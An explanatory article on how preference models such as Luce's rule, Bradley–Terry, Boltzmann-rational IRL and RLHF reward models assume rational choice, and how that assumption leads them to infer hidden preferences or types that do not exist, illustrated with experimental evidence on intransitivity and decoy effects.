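# How assuming rational choice makes preference models infer hidden causes that are not there

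## What does a preference model assume about the people it learns from?

A preference model is a statistical model that infers what people want from what they choose. Economists fit such models to purchases, roboticists to demonstrations of a task, and AI companies to judgments about which of two chatbot answers is better. Because preferences never appear in the data, every such model must assume a rule for how they produce behaviour. This rule is called the choice model (papers also call it a behavioural model, a human model or a planner).

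In an essay on learning human values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans consider a model that assumes people know everything relevant to their choices. In their example, someone who wants a drink walks to a cafe that has already closed, having got the opening hours wrong. The model has no variable for a false belief, so it treats the person as knowing that the cafe was shut. Someone who knew that and wanted a drink would not have gone. The best explanation the model can represent is therefore that the person wanted something else, such as a walk, and it infers a wish that the person did not have.

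The wish for a walk is a spurious latent cause, meaning an inferred preference, goal, belief or type of person that fits the data only because the choice model is wrong.

### Utility, and the noise around it

Most choice models start from utility, a number attached to an option that represents how much the chooser wants it. Because numbers are ordered, preferences must be transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice also ranks tea above juice. Utility is also usually context-free, meaning it does not depend on which other options are available or how the options are presented. Under this assumption, a customer who prefers tea to coffee does not switch to coffee because juice is added to the menu.

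Nobody chooses the same way every time, so modellers add randomness. In a random utility model, each choice maximises a utility drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The best-known rule for noisy choice comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed it in 1959. Give each option $o$ a positive desirability $v(o)$. The probability of choosing it is its share of the total:

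$$P(o) = \frac{v(o)}{\sum_{o'} v(o')}$$

With tea at 3 and coffee at 1, the customer takes tea 75% of the time. Adding juice at 4 lowers tea to 37.5% and coffee to 12.5%, but the odds of tea against coffee are still three to one. This constancy of the odds is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Luce's theorem, which *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates, shows that constant odds and the share formula are the same assumption, as long as each option in every pair has some chance of being chosen.

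This assumption is stronger than it looks. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a model that guesses someone's favourite pet and finds "dog" and "cat" equally likely. If "feline" is added as a third answer, the probability of "dog" drops from 1/2 to 1/3, even though "feline" is just a synonym for "cat". In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem with routes around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, the model gives the left a 50% chance. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers that to 25%, a much bigger drop than they saw in the people they tested.

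The formula that matters most for AI training is a special case. Let desirability grow exponentially with utility, $v = e^{u}$, and cut the menu down to two options. The result is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Suppose A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. Under the model, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. The gap between A and C is 2, so A must beat C 88% of the time. If real judges matched the first two rates but split evenly between A and C, no set of utilities would fit all three results.

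### Choices that unfold over time

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It treats behaviour, such as walking to a cafe, as a series of choices made in different states. A state is the situation at a given moment, including which corner the walker has reached and whether the cafe is open. An action is something the walker can do in that state. The reward function assigns numbers to states and actions, and IRL assumes that the agent is maximising these numbers over time. A discount rate between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so at a rate of 0.9, a drink worth 10 that is three steps away counts for about 7.3 now. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Even unlimited observation would reveal only the policy, so the reward function has to be inferred.

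Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the three choice models on which most IRL algorithms rest. Under optimality the agent always takes a best action, so a single wrong turn has probability zero. Boltzmann rationality is more forgiving. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but worse ones still happen:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

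Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how noisy the agent's choices are. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows its behaviour approaches optimal. If going straight is worth 2 more than turning off, the walker goes straight 73% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, 88% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 3$.

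The remaining model is maximum causal entropy. The agent maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly its probabilities spread over the available actions. The resulting choice formula has the same exponential form as Boltzmann's, but the actions are valued differently. A Boltzmann agent values each action as if it would make no mistakes afterwards, whereas a maximum-entropy agent takes the randomness of its later choices into account.

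The exponential in the Boltzmann formula follows from two assumptions about choice, by an argument that Pitis (2026) gives in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* and that goes back to Luce. The first is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference $d$ between their values, whatever else is available. The second is that better actions are likelier. Write $\psi(d)$ for the odds. With three actions, the odds of $a$ against $b$ times the odds of $b$ against $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ against $c$, so $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1+d_2)$. The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, $e^{\beta d}$, which give the Boltzmann formula. Pitis means this as a standard for designing artificial agents, and grants that IIA fails when actions resemble each other. The proof does not support using the formula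 to describe people.

### Reward models rest on the same rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs, uses the same arithmetic, even though people only compare the outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They treated the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments" and assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which they compare to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the model allowed for human error only if it had no pattern.

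In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) model comparisons and demonstrations as Boltzmann-rational choices from different sets of options. A person making a comparison chooses between the two trajectories on the screen, while a person giving a demonstration chooses from every trajectory they could have produced. Switching a robot off also counts, as a choice of "off" over doing nothing. They warn that when the options aren't written down, the modeller has to guess what they were and may guess wrong.

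In today's language models the rule sits inside the reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score the outputs of an AI system. The most common kind is a Bradley–Terry model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Training adjusts the network to make the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

as small as possible, where $r$ is the score of an answer. A pair costs 0.31 if the answer that the person chose scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Researchers have proposed richer schemes, with rankings of several answers or scores on several dimensions, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that these still decide by a single number or a weighted sum, and so keep transitivity. Pooling adds another assumption. When many evaluators feed one model, the result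 is a single score that depends on how the developers sampled and combined the judgments, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions against taking it for a neutral "human preference".

### A wrong model and undecided data

Utilities and rewards are latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes and the modeller must infer. This inference can fail in two separate ways.

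A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The full-knowledge model of the cafe walk is misspecified because no combination of tastes turns it into a model of a person with a false belief, though it may still reproduce the walk perfectly. In Skalse and Abate's notation, $R^*$ is the true reward function, $g$ is the real process that turns it into behaviour, and $f$ is the process that the model assumes. With unlimited data, the model learns some reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The behaviour matches exactly, but if $f$ differs from $g$, then $R_H$ can differ from $R^*$ in ways that matter. Steinhardt makes a similar point in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, where he explains that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one.

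A latent variable is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, and this can fail even when the model is correct. Adding 10 to every utility in a Bradley–Terry model changes none of its predictions, and neither does doubling every reward in the Boltzmann formula while halving $\beta$. These two cases are mostly harmless, but others are less so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons from annotators with different tastes do not reveal how those tastes are distributed. An even split between two answers could come from two opposed groups or from people who have no preference, and distinguishing these possibilities requires rankings of three or more answers.

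Having too little data is a milder problem than ignoring false beliefs or temptation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that allows for both and showed it one roundabout walk to a vegetarian cafe in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop was closed. The model found several plausible explanations. The walker might have been avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route, wanting noodles without knowing the shop was closed, or wandering more or less at random. The model was right to keep all of these after a single walk, and further walks could narrow them down. A model that assumes full knowledge could not have included the noodle explanation, because it would assume the walker knew the shop was closed.

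### Four forms of spurious latent cause

The mildest error is a wrong weight on a real feature. Steinhardt and Evans run inverse reinforcement learning on the choices of an imaginary Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last. Under the standard model of optimal choice plus noise, someone who cares about the task has no reason to wait, since the work is just as unpleasant later and the reward is slightly smaller. Each idle day therefore counts as evidence that Alice doesn't care. After six days, the model infers with high confidence that finishing matters less to her than the effort it takes. People often put off things they care about deeply, but the model cannot represent that. The weight can also be too high. Steinhardt's example is a record of drink purchases that omits the outside temperature. If another recorded variable rises and falls with the weather,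 the model wrongly attributes people's taste for cold drinks to that variable.

Sometimes the model infers a feature or goal that isn't there, such as the wish for a walk. Steinhardt and Evans give two more examples. In one, a person keeps forgetting a password, and their keystrokes look like those of someone who wants to reset passwords. In the other, a person does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that infers that this person loves boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

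The drink records can also lead a model to infer types of people who don't exist. Steinhardt notes that a model may compensate for the missing temperature data by widening the range of utilities it considers possible for each consumer. If half the customers in the data came in July and half in January, a model that sorts customers into groups would seem to find two distinct types, lovers of cold drinks and lovers of hot drinks, even though every customer has the same tastes and is responding to the weather.

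Finally, the model can record a bias as noise. When Alice does the work on the last possible day, the estimate of how much she cares jumps back to roughly where it started, because the model now attributes her whole record to a high level of randomness and wrongly infers that she is careless. A model can also mistake a perfectly predictable judge for a random one. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. If the three pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, which describes someone who is equally likely to choose either option in every pair. A model can also make more than one of these errors at once. Evans and colleagues consider a person who eats at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. A model that leaves out temptation infers a preference for donuts and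 has to treat the cafe visit as noise, while their own model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe.

A separate problem arises when a model describes behaviour correctly but people misread the description. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. A model that gives smoking a high reward predicts Bob's behaviour well, even in circumstances nobody has observed. The error is to conclude that Bob values smoking and have an assistant offer him cigarettes. The same error can occur with human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that favours a confident tone is then an accurate model of the labeller, and it misleads only if people treat it as an account of what the labeller wants from an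 answer.

Steinhardt and Evans also count Bob's case as misspecification, of a more profound kind, but it calls for a different test. If the walker learns that the cafe is closed, the walks stop, which contradicts what the supposed love of walking predicts. A similar experiment can't rule out the theory that Bob values smoking, because the rival theory, that he is addicted and wishes he were not, also predicts that he will keep smoking.

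## How far do real choices depart from these assumptions?

Alice, Bob and the cafe walker are invented examples. Experiments can test whether real people depart as far from the standard choice models, but this is hard to establish because the noise in those models already allows for some inconsistency. An experimenter has to find variation in choices that no fixed utility plus noise could produce.

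### Preferences that run in circles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to get people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He used five gambles, arranged in even steps from a small chance of a large prize to a better chance of a smaller one. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober repeated the experiment in *Transitivity of Preferences* with prizes in 2007 dollars, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $28 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40. Tversky expected people to overlook the 1-in-24 difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. Between the first and last gambles the difference was 4 in 24, and he expected people to take the better chance. They would then prefer each gamble to the next, but also prefer the last to the first.

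In a first session, 18 students chose between neighbours and between the two extremes. Tversky kept the eight who leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, and played some of their choices for real money. (A second experiment used imaginary job applicants, but it has only three judgments per pair, too few for the later reanalyses.)

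The students did not answer the same way all 20 times, so Tversky needed a version of transitivity for frequencies. Weak stochastic transitivity says that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. By Tversky's test, five of the eight students violated it. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the test, and correcting it reduced the number to one. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later papers that still reported the original result as a demonstration of intransitivity. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues used newer statistical methods in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) and put the number at three.

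Regenwetter and colleagues object to using weak stochastic transitivity as the test of consistent preferences, as well as to the statistics. They imagine an academic adviser who always holds meetings at whichever of three places is nearest to the room where she has just taught. She ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though her ranking is consistent on any given day.

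Their own test asks whether every choice could have come from some consistent ranking, even if the ranking changes between choices. If so, then for any three options

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

The adviser scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and just passes. A colleague who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70% scores 1.1 and fails, although he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. Of Tversky's eight students, one fails by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues also ran the experiment on 18 unscreened students, using two sets of gambles for money and one for gift certificates. One student failed on both money sets, and nobody failed on the gift-certificate set.

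This test is easy to pass, though. One of the 18 participants made circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 49 of 200 three-way comparisons, about as often as coin tosses would, and still passed perfectly. Each option in a pair has a 50% chance of being chosen if a person tosses a coin, and also if they follow a ranking reshuffled at random before each choice, so the test can't distinguish a person whose preferences keep changing from one who has none.

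The newest analysis, by Ranyard and colleagues, is again closer to Tversky's view. They used five data sets on these gambles to compare models that force transitivity with models that allow circles, for instance because people weigh the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. For 41 of 116 people (35%), the best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity. That percentage is hard to interpret because the 116 include 26 people whom the early experimenters screened out and never tested further. In the three studies that tested everyone, the figure was 31 of 77 (40%). For 19 of those 77, the best-supported model also broke the inequality above, so a change of ranking from one choice to the next poorly explains their choices.

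The findings depend heavily on how the data are analysed. *Risky decision making* lists the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues among those that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern, while Ranyard and colleagues find support for it in 4 of that experiment's 18 students. Tversky designed these gambles to produce circular choices, so the 40% figure does not estimate how often people make circular choices when they shop.

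The dispute matters less for fitting a Bradley–Terry model than for a theory of rationality, because the model fails either way. It gives the adviser's three meeting places equal scores, just as it did for the judge whose choices formed a perfect cycle. Some real people also choose as the adviser does. In the combined data from Tversky and from Regenwetter and colleagues, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) found in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* that 4 of the 26 people violate weak stochastic transitivity and yet fit a random utility model.

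Bradley–Terry requires a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, give a counterexample from an experiment in which people judged which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B 100% of the time and B beat C 67% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. These preferences are not circular, and A is plainly the favourite, but no single set of scores fits all three results.

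Bower and Balzano suggest that people compare two districts on whichever features stand out in that pair. Disagreement between people would explain the results just as well. If 67% of judges rank the districts A, B, C, 30% rank them C, A, B and 3% rank them A, C, B, these rankings reproduce all three results exactly.

### What a worse option does to the others

Adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" takes votes from "cat". But adding a similar but inferior option can make the option it resembles more popular. Marketing researchers have called this the attraction effect, or decoy effect, since Huber, Payne and Puto reported it in 1982. The inferior option is the decoy, the option it resembles is the target, and the remaining option is the competitor.

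*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case from Simonson and Tversky. Offered 6 dollars or a nice pen, 36% of people took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46%. Under Luce's rule, that share would have fallen to about 35%.

The result also violates a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. Every random utility model obeys regularity, because a new option can only displace existing ones from first place, so no choice of utilities or noise would let such a model fit this result. However, the meta-analysis *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* found that decoys violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives throughout, but violated regularity only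 when the target was the higher-quality brand.

*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the failed replications that followed. In 2014 Frederick and colleagues showed people photographs of apples and oranges, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy, and found no effect. Yang and Lynn, working independently, had no more success with pictures and verbal descriptions, including a choice between Coca-Cola and Sprite with an off-brand drink as the decoy. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues found no effect in choices between films. Frederick and colleagues concluded that the effect occurs only when options are presented as rows of numbers, which is not how most real goods are presented.

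Hasan and colleagues answered with a large experiment whose plan they registered in advance. About 2,000 people each made 12 choices among three versions of a product, such as laptops rated for battery life and portability. The experimenters varied which version had the decoy, whether people saw numbers or bar charts, how the table was laid out, and the order of the options. When people chose either the target or the competitor, they chose the target about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the decoy had no influence. The share was significantly above 50% in 23 of the 24 combinations of format and order.

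That is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't overturn the failures. People can still read the attribute values directly from a bar chart of battery life, which they can't do with a photograph of an orange. The choices were also hypothetical, and some of the products came from an earlier study where they had produced strong effects. For the products with new values, the target's share was nearer 58%, and only 11 of the 24 combinations were significant on their own.

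In shops the effect seems to be much smaller. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, studied 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better rated, and inferred which other wines were available from what other customers bought in the same shop that day. When those other wines were on average both more expensive and worse rated than one of the pair, that wine gained roughly 1%. The effect nearly disappeared among people who bought wine often.

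Devine and colleagues did not control what was on the shelves, and their reconstruction omits any bottle that nobody bought. Since nobody buys the worst decoys, this omission may hide part of the effect. Shops also stock what their customers like, which could produce part of the effect. Even so, the size of this departure seems to depend heavily on where the data come from, since the shift was one point in wine purchases and ten points in a survey.

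### The same options, shown differently

Framing effects, as Di Crosta, Marin and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Changing Decisions*, come from changing how the options are presented, whereas the attraction effect comes from changing the menu. The experiment by Hasan and colleagues measures one simple case of framing well, because it showed the same three products in all six possible orders. People chose the target over the competitor 66% of the time when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor last, but 56% of the time when the target came first, the competitor second and the decoy last. The target did worst in the two orders with the competitor in the middle, perhaps because it is then harder to notice that the target beats the decoy. A utility that depends only on the products cannot produce this ten-point gap, because the products are the same in every order.

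Timing can reverse an effect as well as weaken it. Hasan and colleagues describe work by Evans and colleagues on judgments about shapes on a screen. The decoy made people choose the target more often when the target, decoy and competitor appeared side by side in that order, but less often when they appeared one after another in the same order. Evans and colleagues explain the reversal by memory, arguing that people gather evidence more slowly for something they saw earlier. People may also change their minds as a reward comes closer, as hyperbolic discounting describes.

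### Simulated demonstrators and human ones

All of this evidence comes from choices between a few options. For behaviour that unfolds over time, another test is whether methods that work on simulated demonstrators also work on people. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study that trained more than 500,000 agents. In adversarial imitation learning, one network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded when the network mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. The study had demonstrations from both people and agents trained by reinforcement learning for two tasks with a simulated robot hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. A trained agent is a reasonable stand-in for an optimal demonstrator because its training pushes it to maximise a known reward.

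The best settings depended on whether the demonstrator was a trained agent or a person. Showing the judging network the demonstrator's actions as well as the resulting states usually helped with trained agents, but with people it was better to leave the actions out. The human data also needed stronger safeguards against overfitting, which suggests that people have more quirks that a network can overfit to.

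One reason Orsini and colleagues offer is that people stop to think. As a result, the same state is paired in the data with doing nothing most of the time and with the useful action only occasionally. A Boltzmann model has no variable for thinking time, so it would have to assign a higher value to doing nothing than to the useful action.

Some of the gap has causes other than how people choose. The human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, while the learner always had to run for 200 steps, and some of the hammering demonstrations look like failures. Orsini and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from two tasks, but their result is still a reason to distrust a method that has only worked on simulated demonstrators, especially when the simulation follows the same choice model that the method assumes.

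### Noise and pattern

Some of these departures do little harm if there is enough data. Hasan and colleagues showed the decoy equally often with each version of a product, so pooling their data and ignoring the decoys would largely cancel the bias. A shop has no reason to balance its displays this way. Suppose customers would split evenly between A and B, but the shop always displays a poor imitation of A, which shifts the split to 60 to 40 for A. A model fitted only to the purchases of A and B gives A a utility 0.41 higher than B's. The margin of error on A's share is about ten points after 100 purchases and about one point after 10,000. The extra data only makes the estimate more precise, and the preference it measures would still disappear if the shop removed the imitation.

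Collecting more data averages out random slips, but it does not remove the effect of systematic errors that look like a hidden cause. What a preference model can safely infer therefore depends on how much of the inconsistency in its data is random and how much is systematic.

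## Why does a wrong model invent causes instead of only predicting badly?

A wrong choice model often predicts well, so the modeller may not notice that it is wrong. Fitting adjusts the model's hidden quantities until its predictions resemble the data, but no step checks those quantities against anything in the chooser's mind. If the model has no variable for what drove a choice, fitting uses another variable to account for the choice.

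### What the fitting procedure aims at

Modellers usually fit preference models by maximum likelihood, which means picking the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. (Minimising the loss of a Bradley–Terry reward model is the same thing.) To describe what happens when the model is wrong, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities $q$ lie from the real ones $p$:

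$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{o} p(o)\,\log\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

The sum runs over the options. It is zero if the model gives every option its real probability, and positive otherwise. If buyers split evenly between two products and a model predicts 66 to 34, the divergence is about 0.054. The divergence is also the average evidence against the model per purchase, so after 100 purchases, the even split will typically fit the data better by a factor of $e^{5.4}$, or about 220.

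Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the link to maximum likelihood in a few lines. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood per choice approaches

$$\sum_o p(o)\log q(o) = \sum_o p(o)\log p(o) - D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model's parameters, so maximising the likelihood also minimises the divergence. If the model is correct, the true parameters bring the divergence to zero. If it is misspecified, the estimate still converges, but to the parameters that bring the predictions closest to the real probabilities, called the pseudo-true parameters. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, built a general theory of such estimates on earlier work by Berk and Huber, and warned that the limit may not match the parameter the researcher cares about.

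*The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the pseudo-true parameter "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification" and adds that it can still be useful if it has a scientific interpretation. That condition is hard to meet in a preference model. The divergence depends only on the probabilities of choices, so two very different accounts of a person's tastes score equally well if they assign the same probabilities to choices. There is also no general method for interpreting such parameters. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), a page of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, lists their interpretation among the things he wants to understand better.

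### Surer of the wrong value

More data makes a pseudo-true estimate more precise without moving it towards the truth. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows this with a machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, the work done would be $\beta$ times the effort, and the true $\beta$ is 0.65. Friction reduces the real machine's work by a larger fraction at higher effort, but the model leaves friction out and fits a straight line.

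Eleven observations with efforts between 2 and 6 give an estimate of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.023, about five standard deviations from the true value. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, which is 17 standard deviations from the true value. O'Hagan writes, "With more data we become more sure of these wrong values."

The wrong value also depends on where the data come from. With unlimited data, the estimate would be 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6, but 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, where friction matters less. Steinhardt also uses the example of a straight line fitted to a curve to distinguish this error from overfitting. A model overfits when it fits the noise in too little data, so more data fixes the problem. More data does not remove misspecification error, because a different line fits best on each part of the curve. Bayesian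 methods have the same problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, as data accumulate, the probability concentrates near the same closest-fitting values.

### A taste for premium goods

In a preference model, the menus people face correspond to the machine's range of efforts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop sells a premium and a plain version of many products. Buyers are indifferent between them, so if the shop displayed only those two versions, sales would split 50 to 50. But beside every premium product, the shop displays a decoy that costs the same but is worse. The shares become 65% premium, 33% plain and 2% decoy. This decoy effect is about as large as the strongest that Hasan and colleagues found for any order of the options, and far larger than the one in the supermarket wine data.

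An analyst fits a logit model, the economists' name for Luce's rule with exponential utilities. Set the utility of the plain version at zero, and let the model learn one weight for "premium" and another for the decoy. The best fit is

$$w_{\text{premium}} = \ln\frac{65}{33} \approx 0.68, \qquad w_{\text{decoy}} = \ln\frac{2}{33} \approx -2.80$$

These weights reproduce all three shares exactly, so the divergence on this data is zero and no test of fit will reveal the error. But the model predicts that without the decoy, premium would take 65/98, or 66%, of sales, when its true share is 50%. Because the weight belongs to the feature "premium" and not to any one product, the model will also predict the same advantage for a premium version of something the shop has never sold.

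The error appears in the weight on "premium" because of how logit models are fitted. A small increase in a feature's weight changes the log-likelihood in proportion to the number of purchases with that feature in the data minus the number the model predicts, so the two numbers must be equal at the best fit. The decoy caused extra premium purchases, and the model can match them only by giving "premium" a higher weight. If the premium versions also had green labels and the analyst had recorded only the labels, the model would have attributed the same purchases to a preference for green labels.

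Suppose now that the shop displays the decoy only some of the time, and that the analyst again uses a single weight for "premium" throughout. The estimate depends on how often the decoy is there:

| Purchases made with the decoy on display | Weight on "premium" | Predicted premium share without the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.06 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 65% |
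| 100% | 0.68 | 66% |

The buyers are the same in every row. The supposed taste for premium goods measures how the shop arranges its shelves.

A reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable learner would not keep fitting a line to an obvious parabola, but would try other curves until one fit. This objection is fair for the middle rows of the table. At 50%, the model predicts a premium share of about 57% with the decoy and 58% without it, while the real shares are 65% and 50%. An analyst who compared the two displays would see that the model was missing something. In the last row, the model already fits perfectly, so the same comparison would not reveal a problem.

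When O'Hagan added a free-form correction to the straight line, predictions within the range of the data became good and kept improving with more data. But the data could no longer determine $\beta$, because for any value of $\beta$ there is some correction that makes the model match reality perfectly. Only outside knowledge helped, such as the assumption that friction is zero at zero effort and increases with effort. The equivalent for the shop would be knowing in advance which way a decoy shifts people's choices.

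### A decoy effect that isn't there

An analyst who knows about decoys can make the opposite mistake. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, describes a food-delivery platform with a sushi restaurant, a pizzeria, and a new high-end sushi restaurant that nobody orders from. Half the customers prefer the ordinary sushi to the pizza, and half prefer the pizza. The platform's recommender shows the new restaurant to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Among customers who see only the two older restaurants, 10% order sushi. Among those who see all three, 90% do. The new restaurant didn't change anyone's order. The difference looks like a large decoy effect only because the recommender sorted the customers by taste before they chose.

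Wang removes the apparent jump in the ordinary sushi's share, from 10% to 90%, by asking what the share would be if everybody saw the same menu. Half the customers saw each menu, so those who picked ordinary sushi from all three restaurants make up 45% of the total, and they would also pick it from two. Another 5% did pick it from two, and everyone else chose pizza over it. Its share would therefore be exactly 50% on the shorter menu. On the longer menu it would be between 45% and 50%, since some of that 5% might have preferred the new restaurant if they had seen it.

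This calculation assumes that every customer has a fixed ranking, which someone who believes in decoy effects would deny. Wang also proves that customers with fixed rankings can produce any pattern of choices if they are sorted into menus in the right way. So an analyst who has only a record of menus and purchases, and doesn't know how the menus came about, cannot tell whether the decoy changed people's choices or the recommender selected who would see it.

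### Alice's nine days

In the decoy example, the misfit distorted the estimated weight of a feature. In the case of Alice, who leaves a tedious task to the last of nine days, it distorts the estimate of her goals first and then the estimate of noise in her choices. Steinhardt and Evans model her as choosing each day between working, which has a utility of −1, and waiting, which has a utility of 0. Working earns her a reward $R$ later, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay, but she gets no reward if she starts after day nine. The analyst knows the utility of working and the delay penalty, and has to infer $R$. Their "Optimal" model assumes that she chooses optimally apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown strength.

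A small calculation shows why the model treats waiting as such strong evidence that Alice doesn't care. Suppose the Boltzmann parameter $\beta$ is 3. If $R$ is 0, working loses 1 and waiting loses nothing, so the model predicts that she'll wait 95% of the time. If $R$ is 4, working today brings a net 3, but so does working tomorrow, apart from the tiny penalty, so the model predicts that she'll wait about half the time. Each day of waiting is weak evidence on its own, but the model multiplies the daily probabilities, so six days of waiting have a probability of about 0.75 in the first case and 0.016 in the second. The data therefore favour an Alice who doesn't care by nearly 50 to 1.

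In Steinhardt and Evans's run, the model also had to infer how noisy Alice's choices were, yet six days of waiting still led it to conclude that she didn't care. When she finished on day nine, the model attributed her choices to noise, because a noise-free optimal agent would have done the task on the first day or never, so no value of $R$ alone explains the whole sequence. Very noisy choices carry little information about what the chooser wants, so the estimate of $R$ then returned to its starting point.

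The other model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which Alice values something $d$ days away at only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. Suppose $k$ is 1, $R$ is 4, and the reward arrives two days after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth $-1 + 4/3 \approx 0.33$ to her, and working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5$, so she puts it off. The next day she faces the same choice and puts it off again. On day nine the only alternative is to get nothing, which is worse than 0.33, so she works. Hyperbolic discounting therefore accounts for all nine days without any noise.

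The model with discounting remained uncertain whether Alice cared, since she would have spent the first eight days waiting either way. Adding the missing variable thus replaced a false conclusion with uncertainty, and Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between the two models would be wider with a longer deadline. The comparison somewhat favors the second model, though, because Steinhardt and Evans invented Alice and knew which bias to add, while someone fitting a model to a real procrastinator would have to guess.

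### A large error that costs almost nothing

Maximum likelihood favors the model that best predicts behavior, even if that model is wrong about the person's goals. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that infers a love of boring tasks is wrong only on the last day. A model that includes the real goal could predict every day correctly, but only if it also captures how each task leads to the goal. If it gets two days wrong, it does worse than the false model.

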